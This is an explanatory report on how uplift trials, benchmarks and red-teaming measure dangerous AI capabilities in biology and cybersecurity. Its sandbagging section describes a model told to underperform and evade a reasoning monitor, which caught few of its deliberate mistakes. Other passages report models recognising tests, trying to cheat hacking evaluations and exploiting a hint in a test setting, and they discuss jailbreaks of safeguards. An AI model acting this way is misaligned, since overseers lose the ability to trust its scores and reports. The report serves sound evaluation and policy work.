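In Active Site's trial, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

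The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping human cells alive and growing, which 68.8% managed with AI and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant (79.7% against 62.5%) when Hong and colleagues counted only people who attended at least 35 sessions, but leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

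The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of a positive effect. The team devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the preregistered measure. Still, AI most likely helped people get further without enabling many more of them to finish.

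The specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed about the trial had expected a much larger effect. On average, they predicted that 12% of participants would finish without AI and 27% with it. According to METR (2026), a research organisation, several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the result. METR's Luca Righetti worked on the trial. Participants in the AI group rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

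There is little laboratory evidence beyond this trial. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), made the same comparison with about ten volunteers, too few for a reliable estimate.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect. The company Scale AI and the research group SecureBio gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some problems were multiple choice, and others involved writing code or designing a procedure. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

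The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. The difference doesn't matter here, but it would if a rule set its limit at, say, a fourfold increase.

The design was less rigorous than Active Site's. Ten participants without a science background switched between AI and no AI in a fixed order, so only the other 47 were randomly assigned. A few people also found some of the questions and answers online. These faults probably don't explain such a large effect, especially since AI helped on seven of the eight sets.

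The exception was a long virology problem, on which people scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. All of them had received the paper that described the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the task, finding the right source. If so, some of the uplift on the other problems came from faster searching. But the researchers had left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence either way.

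### Why the results clash

Both groups of researchers used the leading models of mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. The tasks explain more of it. A model can often supply the whole answer to a problem on a computer, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In a laboratory, someone still has to keep the cells free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy.

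Bad advice also does more damage in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. Hong and colleagues found in the participants' transcripts that the models had often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Such an error can waste days of laboratory work, and a novice may not realise that the model's advice caused the problem.

The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate problems, whereas Active Site's main measure required participants to complete three tasks in a row. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of three tasks, and AI raises the chance at one of them to 65%. The chance of completing all three rises only from 12.5% to about 16%, and a trial would need thousands of people to detect that increase reliably.

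In a dispute, a government and a developer could each accurately cite a different one of these results. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether novices can make a pathogen, because making one requires physical work. The computer study may be better evidence about planning, or about how much a model could help someone who has laboratory skills but lacks particular knowledge.

### Anthropic's own trials

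Developers seldom report uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed one by Anthropic and none by the six other developers it compared. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

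*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) cites the trial as part of the evidence that left the company unable to rule out dangerous uplift from Opus 4. But the ratio depends on how low the control group scored. If the control group averaged 10 marks out of 100, a group averaging 25 would score 2.5 times as high, yet its plans might still be unworkable. The groups were also small, so one unusually good or bad participant can shift the ratio a lot.

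By the time it announced Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic was testing biologists with PhD-level training. They had 16 hours to write a full procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the work. According to Anthropic, the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the Mythos group did not get its average below 1.8, the level Anthropic had set as notable.

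This trial gave its control group an older model, so it measured marginal uplift, which came to 2.3 fewer critical failures. But participants in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than those who later used its successor. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. If scheduling or chance can make a newer model look worse by that much, it may also explain some of the gain attributed to Mythos.

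In a second trial that April, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. There was no control group, so the graders had to judge from the plans how much the model had contributed.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, one of the two models in the June dispute, in a chemistry trial where seven people had the model and three did not. It reported "significant uplift" but not the two groups' scores. A separate exercise, on protecting crops from an engineered fungus, produced the result that worried the company most. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an expert in language models. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could substitute for rare expertise.

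All six teams had the model, so the exercise could not show whether the specialists would have won without it. Even if all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, released in September, the specialists did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Five or six teams are too few to establish that either kind is better.

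Graders estimated that the June teams' two days of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would be a very large gain in speed, but it is based on expert estimates rather than a comparison with a control group. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 findings, encouraged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to arrange independent risk assessments.

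Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible for any one model, but the untested gains could add up over several small releases.

### Novice hackers

In cybersecurity, the test is closer to the real activity, because an attacker also works at a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, which commissioned it, between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave AI tools to half of the 157 participants and set everyone three simulated multi-stage attacks.

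Hardly anyone completed the harder two, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Much of the novices' gain came on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and stay motivated. The models' safeguards were on, and half of the participants with AI had a request refused. Of these, 40% needed at least three follow-up attempts, so the trial measured safeguards as well as capabilities.

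RAND published this result on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer, had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. It used models available that April and instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The May finding was correct for the chatbots of 2025 but was already out of date when it appeared. But nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the new result does not show that a novice could now break into a well-guarded company.

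### What a null result is worth

A null result means that researchers found no statistically significant effect. Its value as evidence depends on the trial's power, which is the chance that the trial would detect an effect of a given size if that effect were real.

Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a task without a model and 10% with it. Doubling the number of people who can do something dangerous might matter a great deal, but in two groups of 75 it means about four successes against seven or eight, a difference that luck can easily hide. At the usual significance level of 5%, a trial of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in five. To detect it 80% of the time, a common target, the trial would need about 430 people in each group, or about 740 at a stricter significance level of 0.5%. At the 5% level, two groups of 75 would reach the 80% target only if the model raised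 success from 5% to 20%.

An official can work out how far such a result should change their mind. If the official thinks the model is equally likely to double success or make no difference, a trial with 75 people per group will give a null result 79% of the time if the model doubles success and 95% of the time if it does nothing. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to only about 45%. With 430 people per group, a null result would lower it to about 17%.

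Active Site's trial had about 75 people per group, enough for 90% power if 18.8% of people finished without AI and 40.4% with it, as its designers expected. But the tasks were much harder than the pilot tests had suggested. Given how few people finished, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and has more power to do so. The result is good evidence against the large effect that experts had predicted, and weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

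Many trials are smaller. In the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, the median number of participants was 110, or about 55 per group in a two-group trial. A small trial can still be informative if it scores everyone's work instead of counting rare successes. Anthropic would have considered a low enough number of critical failures notable, and the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged more than twice that number. Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the trial tested writing a procedure, which is much further from causing harm than carrying one out.

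### Proving that uplift is below a limit

A finding of no significant uplift does not show that uplift is below the limit. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, and researchers reject that assumption only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. A trial with ten people will nearly always fail to reject it, so a developer that wanted a null result could get one by recruiting too few participants.

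An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. Researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as unimportant, and assume that the true effect is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use this method for generic medicines. The maker usually has to show that the amount of drug reaching the blood is between 80% and 125% of the amount from the original, allowing for chance. If the maker tests too few people, the range of uncertainty is too wide and the medicine fails.

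For a model, the two sides could agree in advance on a margin of 5 percentage points. After the trial, the researchers would calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If its upper end is below 5 points, the developer has shown that uplift is under the margin. This test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true uplift is at the margin. A full equivalence test also checks the lower end, which is unnecessary here because a model that makes attackers perform worse is not a danger.

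If 5% of people succeed with or without the model, a trial would need about 235 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points or more. To rule out an increase of 2 points or more, it would need almost 1,500 per group.

Active Site did not set out to run such a test, but its figures show why the margin has to be set before the results are known. Someone who chose it afterwards could have got either verdict. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the upper end of the 90% interval at about 5 percentage points. The models would have passed easily with a margin of 10 points, while with a margin of 5 the verdict would depend on which standard formula the statistician used. They would have failed if the limit had been "less than double the success rate without AI".

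The right margin depends on how many people might attempt an attack and how much damage each success would do, so statistics cannot determine it. Uplift on a task also may not translate directly into risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only an opinion, but a regulator would need some such estimate to set a margin.

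A trial may also find neither significant uplift nor proof that uplift is below the margin. The party that bears the burden of persuasion then loses.

### Attackers, attacks and models outside the trial

Trials measure the average effect on participants, but a catastrophe may need only one exceptional person. If one person in 1,000 could use a model to cause one, a group of 75 volunteers would have about a 7% chance of including such a person. Even if nobody in the group succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 4%, or 40 successes among 1,000 people who tried. Recruiting experts would help, but they are harder to find than undergraduates. METR also points out that success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure.

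No trial covers a whole attack. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not ask participants to join the separate steps into one project. Real attackers would have to obtain everything themselves without drawing attention, so the success rates in the trial may be too high. But attackers can also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, pay for help, or add software that makes a model easier to use. These differences could make the rates too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

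Officials may not see all the evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for commercial or security reasons. If officials see only the published trials, they can't tell whether the missing ones found more uplift or less. With a public register of trials, like the one that exposed missing antidepressant studies, they would at least know which results to ask for.

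Rigorous trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Active Site's took four people more than a year of work and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four leading models while it was running. A developer usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, relying on quicker tests in between, and using each trial to check how well those tests predict what people can do. A warning that comes after release is still useful if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can tighten its safeguards, but the trial would have to come before release for a model that anybody can download.

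## Benchmark scores and comparison with other models

Uplift trials are slow, so developers and governments rely mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a model attempts on its own. A score such as 58% does not show by itself that a model is dangerous. That claim also depends on which tasks were chosen, how well people do on them, what score is considered worrying, and the assumption that a model that does well on the tasks could help with real harm. Developers and governments can accept the score and still disagree about any of these.

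### The Virology Capabilities Test

The research group SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. PhD-level virologists wrote and checked its 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes an experiment, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works.

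SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 56% for the company's newest model at the time.

The models probably know more than the experts about these problems, but the all-or-nothing marking exaggerates their lead. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, while someone who managed 91% would get about 57% right, or about two and a half times as many.

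Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieved. Recent models pass both easily. Even Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handles Fable 5's blocked requests, scored 47%, so officials can no longer use the thresholds to tell current models apart.

OpenAI links the test to real harm by assuming that one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory knowledge, especially of how to fix failed experiments. Active Site's laboratory trial checked that assumption fairly directly. Novices in the AI group could use OpenAI's o3, which had scored about 44% on the virology test, twice the experts' average, but they finished the core tasks no more often than novices without AI. A model may be able to diagnose a failed experiment from an expert's careful description, but a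 novice may not notice the important details or know how to describe them. The trial was small, so it weakens the assumption without disproving it. A high score on the virology test is good evidence for the capability claim but much weaker evidence for the uplift claim.

Developers don't base their decisions on this test. For Mythos 5, Anthropic called its automated biology tests one indicator among several, and said it would have assumed the model could help people make known weapons unless there was compelling evidence that it could not.

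### A simulated attack on a company network

In the spring, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos on two simulated networks, including one it had built called "The Last Ones". That network has about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, ten attempts at a multi-step attack. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two finished it six and seven times out of ten.

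This exercise is more direct evidence of real-world danger than a virology quiz, because the model carries out an attack. The institutes still concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders or security software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The average step reached is also a rough measure. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

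With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. A rate of 10% may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, early failures might alert the defenders, so the same score suggests more danger to a clinic that nobody is monitoring than to a bank with a security team.

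### Why a score can be too low

Testers can get a low score by restricting how many tokens a model can use. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks so that it could compare them with older models. The institute says this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't measure how long a task they can handle. A developer who presented the limited result as its model's maximum would be misusing it.

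Refusals also distort scores. On the virology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 56% when OpenAI counted its refusals as wrong answers and 63% when it counted them as right ones. SecureBio left refusals out and got 58% for a pre-release version. All three figures are well above both thresholds, so the counting method doesn't change the result. But on OpenAI's 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, which has a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as right. Astra therefore passed either two or three of OpenAI's four tests of help for novices, depending on how refusals are counted. OpenAI counted them as right, which is the cautious choice but gives only an upper limit on the model's ability. Testing a version without safeguards usually gives a clearer answer, although Anthropic's version of Mythos 5.1 without them still occasionally refused.

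Sometimes a low score reflects the marking scheme rather than the model's ability. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, and two older models scored higher. Anthropic found that the model's answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earn marks, so it did not treat the result as a loss of ability. That was reasonable, but an official should be wary if a developer explains away only the results it dislikes.

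A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The monitor caught nearly all of the older GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

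Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it sandbags without being told to. Anthropic looked for unprompted sandbagging in 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's biology and cyber tests and found no sign of any that would have affected the results. But Anthropic used another model to grade the transcripts, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that a capable model can keep evidence of sandbagging out of a transcript.

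Sandbagging is a bigger worry if models can recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of such recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. The true figure could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In some conversations, the tool's output described the exchange as an evaluation although the model had never mentioned one. Anthropic chose conversations that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the results don't show how often this happens.

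Recognising a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model then tries less hard. Recognition is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the model could refuse in tests and comply elsewhere.

### Why a score can be too high

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI warned that some of these flaws might have been in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that.

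OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. The original 100% score may have been inflated, but OpenAI was right that Astra was much better at hacking. Fresh tasks are usually the best way to settle whether a model had seen the answers.

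Models can also find shortcuts in the test. UK AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found that all of them tried to get round the rules of its hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Officials shouldn't simply discard such results, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some hacking skill even though it has not solved the task.

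A test can also be easier than the real task. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. They then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. If they had stopped after the first success, a critic could fairly have said that the result proved little about real browsers.

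Biologists can't check their tests in this way, because nobody should build the pathogen. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments to evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It doubts that a high score means the designs would work. Anthropic also raised the threshold for "high concern" on this test. In June, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for one pathogen, but by September it had to meet all the criteria for all ten pathogens. The change didn't affect safeguards, because Anthropic already applied its biological safeguards to these models. But in a contested case, a developer that changes a threshold between models should explain why.

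### "Other models can do this too"

Anthropic used this defence in June, when it reported that eight other models had reproduced the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report. Under this marginal-risk argument, restricting one model adds little safety if attackers can switch to another.

This argument is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, which attackers can run unmonitored on their own computers. If the alternative is GPT-5.5, OpenAI can still close an attacker's account, and the government could restrict that model too. The argument also gets stronger as a model ages. In its 2025 tests, UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at hacking, and the gap has since narrowed. Restricting the leading model may therefore give defenders only a few months, though that could still be worthwhile if they use the time to repair their software.

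The comparison can also backfire. If a drug company defended a contaminated medicine by showing that its competitors' medicines had the same contamination, a regulator would recall them all. What Amazon's researchers obtained was probably harmless, but if eight models could all help someone shut down a power grid, that would be a reason to act on all eight.

Comparing each model only with the one before it also hides how quickly small increases add up. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if a company released a model every two months, each release would increase the length by only about a third, but after a year the tasks would be almost six times as long. Officials should therefore compare a new model both with the best one available today, to see what restricting the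 new model would achieve, and with those available at a fixed date, such as a year earlier, to see how far the overall danger has grown.

Two models can reproduce the same result and still differ in capability. In the post reporting its reproduction tests, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Opus 4.8 reproduced the demonstration, but it turned flaws into working attacks in only 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, according to Data Science Dojo's summary of Anthropic's launch. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also reproduced the demonstration. When UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on its successor, Kimi K3, the model did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

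A benchmark could have helped settle whether Amazon's technique opened up the whole model, as officials said. Testers could have taken exploit tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 fails, and tried them on Fable 5 using the technique. If Fable 5 had also failed, the officials' claim would have been much weaker.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

A government can test an open-weight model without its developer's help. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on cloud servers. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published results to check that the model was working properly.

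CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public. CAISI committed to the set in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which DeepSeek did worst. It combined the results with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time.

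CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models and roughly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two estimates. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on CAISI's private software test and 32% to 46% on its hacking test. Answers to private tasks are less likely to have leaked, which favours CAISI's estimate, but DeepSeek can't check those tasks for mistakes.

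Critics have questioned CAISI's motives. After it published an evaluation of an earlier DeepSeek model in 2025, the open-source developer Eric Hartford dismissed the report as politics rather than neutral science. The finding that a Chinese competitor is behind suits CAISI's promotional role. CAISI partly answered this criticism by committing to its benchmarks in advance, though it still selected them itself.

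The evaluation also provides weaker evidence about misuse than its overall ranking suggests. Only one of the nine benchmarks tested hacking, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a subset of the tasks. Because CAISI gave each field equal weight, a fifth of the overall result depends on that estimate. Three months later, the two institutes also based their cyber rating of Kimi K3 on a single benchmark, and said this made it less certain than their ratings of other models.

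DeepSeek took no part in the evaluation, so it could not steer the tests, but its engineers might have known how to get better performance from the model. An evaluation without the developer is therefore more convincing when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds none.

### What should come with a score

Two careful testers can get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. CAISI says its results on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token budgets. Anyone who relies on a score in a dispute should therefore report at least the following:

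- **The model:** the exact version, and whether its safeguards were on. UK AISI got stronger hacking results from a newer version of the same Mythos model.
- **Prompts and tools:** the full instructions, and any software, internet access or helper models.
- **Budget:** the limits on tokens, time and money, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them.
- **Runs:** the number of attempts and how the score combines them. OpenAI's ExploitBench score gives full credit if any of five attempts takes control of the target. A model that succeeds in 40% of single attempts would do so on about 92% of tasks.
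- **Uncertainty:** a confidence interval, and any part of the score that the testers estimated.
- **Refusals and baseline:** how the testers counted refusals, and who the human comparison group were.

UK AISI does some of this in its charts. For example, it notes that older models had ten runs at each task and newer models had five.

The other side should also see at least a sample of the transcripts, because a test can have faults that don't show in the total score. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, exactly one of five candidates was correct, but OpenAI didn't tell the model this. By reading transcripts, its staff discovered that some early versions of Astra had worked it out from the name of a setting. The final model scored zero on the test, so nobody could have spotted the problem from that score.

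## Red-team findings about a model's safeguards

Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do. Developers and governments use red-teaming to find out whether its safeguards contain that ability. Testers try to make the model do harm or get past its protections, and people can easily read too much into the result, whether the testers find a way through or give up.

### What a bypass proves

A single successful attack disproves a claim that safeguards never fail, but Anthropic had claimed only that breaking Fable 5's safeguards would be "extremely difficult". In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier described the safeguards as a guarantee that nobody could use the model for cyberattacks, and pointed out that the guarantee had lasted only days. The speed of Amazon's success is evidence against Anthropic's weaker claim too, but how strong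 that evidence is depends on what the researchers obtained from the model.

Bypassing a model's safeguards proves little about harm until someone examines the output, which may be dangerous or may be something any programmer could find in a textbook. But other testers who have the instructions can repeat the bypass, so developers and governments rarely need to argue for long about whether it exists.

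### What a failed search proves

When testers find no failures, they can use the statistical rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate, provided their trials were independent and random. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in N such trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/N, which is 0.3% for a thousand trials.

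The rule works well for light bulbs, but jailbreaks violate three of its assumptions. The first is that the trials are a random sample of what the system will face, whereas attackers choose the requests most likely to work. The second is that the trials are independent. If a team's 1,000 attempts are 50 variations on each of 20 ideas, the team has tested something closer to 20 cases, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. The third is that the failure rate is constant. Once someone posts a working method online, anyone can use it, and a filter that had never failed may fail thousands of times in a day.

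In a 2024 contest, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless questions, and someone found a universal jailbreak within about a week.

A red team's failure to find a flaw is evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to find the flaw if it did exist. For example, an official might think there is a 50% chance that a model has a universal jailbreak that a determined attacker could find. If a red team would find such a jailbreak 80% of the time, its failure lowers the official's estimate to about 17%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 44%.

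Before Fable 5's release, several teams spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Those hours could come from a few excellent hackers working for months or from many people working for an afternoon. An official would also want to know whether the testers could see which requests the classifiers had flagged, whether Anthropic had exempted their accounts from closure, and whether anyone paid them for success. The finding also depends on what "universal" means. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners were still looking for a standard definition when the model returned.

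One way to judge a red team is to test its methods on other models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI reported attacking four leading models under identical conditions, seeking help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the same effort broke two other models, the failure to break Fable 5 is fairly good evidence that its safeguards were stronger than theirs, though it doesn't show that Fable 5 would withstand an attacker with $300,000. FAR.AI published the results four weeks after Fable 5 came back with its new classifier, so they probably don't apply to the version that Amazon tested.

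### The safety margin

Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** for example, writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
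- **Benign:** debugging, or repairing known flaws.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to block everything in the top two groups. Because of the safety margin, they also block much of the low-risk group and some benign requests. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a hypothetical case, users send 10,000 cybersecurity requests, 100 of them harmful. A filter with a narrow margin blocks 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, while one with a wide margin blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. Of the 1,309 extra requests that the wide margin blocks, 1,300 are harmless, so someone who gets one of them past the filter will usually have gained nothing dangerous.

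Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes these from universal jailbreaks and from narrow harmful ones, which produce one specific dangerous behaviour. At the end of June, it said every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor.

If that is right, the bypass existed partly because Anthropic had been cautious. With a narrower safety margin, Fable 5 might have answered the researchers' requests, and nobody would have reported a failure. A government that treats every bypass as a breach therefore gives developers a reason to narrow their margins, which would let more harmful requests through. Developers have a better reason to narrow them when a measure also counts how often ordinary users are refused help with harmless requests. The index that Artificial Analysis launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026) rates models on how well they answer harmless requests and how reliably they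 refuse harmful ones, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

The exploit demonstration is harder to place in the margin. Anthropic's list puts exploit development in the high-risk group, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. An official could reasonably say that the classifiers missed something they were meant to catch. Anthropic answers that this demonstration was routine defensive work. But it published the four groups only after the dispute, when it already knew how it wanted Amazon's finding classified.

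### A scale for severity

Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with other companies in June. It based the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Anthropic's early draft, published in July, has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

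Testers give a jailbreak a score on four criteria and add up the scores:

- **Capability gain (beyond existing tools):** the top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up. If an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones, the score drops.
- **Breadth:** a technique scores zero if it works on only one software flaw.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** the score is higher if someone who knows the technique needs little skill with language models to turn it into an attack.
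- **Discoverability:** a technique that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that exposed servers around the world in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

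The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it if they think the criteria understate the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, because it becomes worse in combination with other known jailbreaks, or because a single output is alarming in itself.

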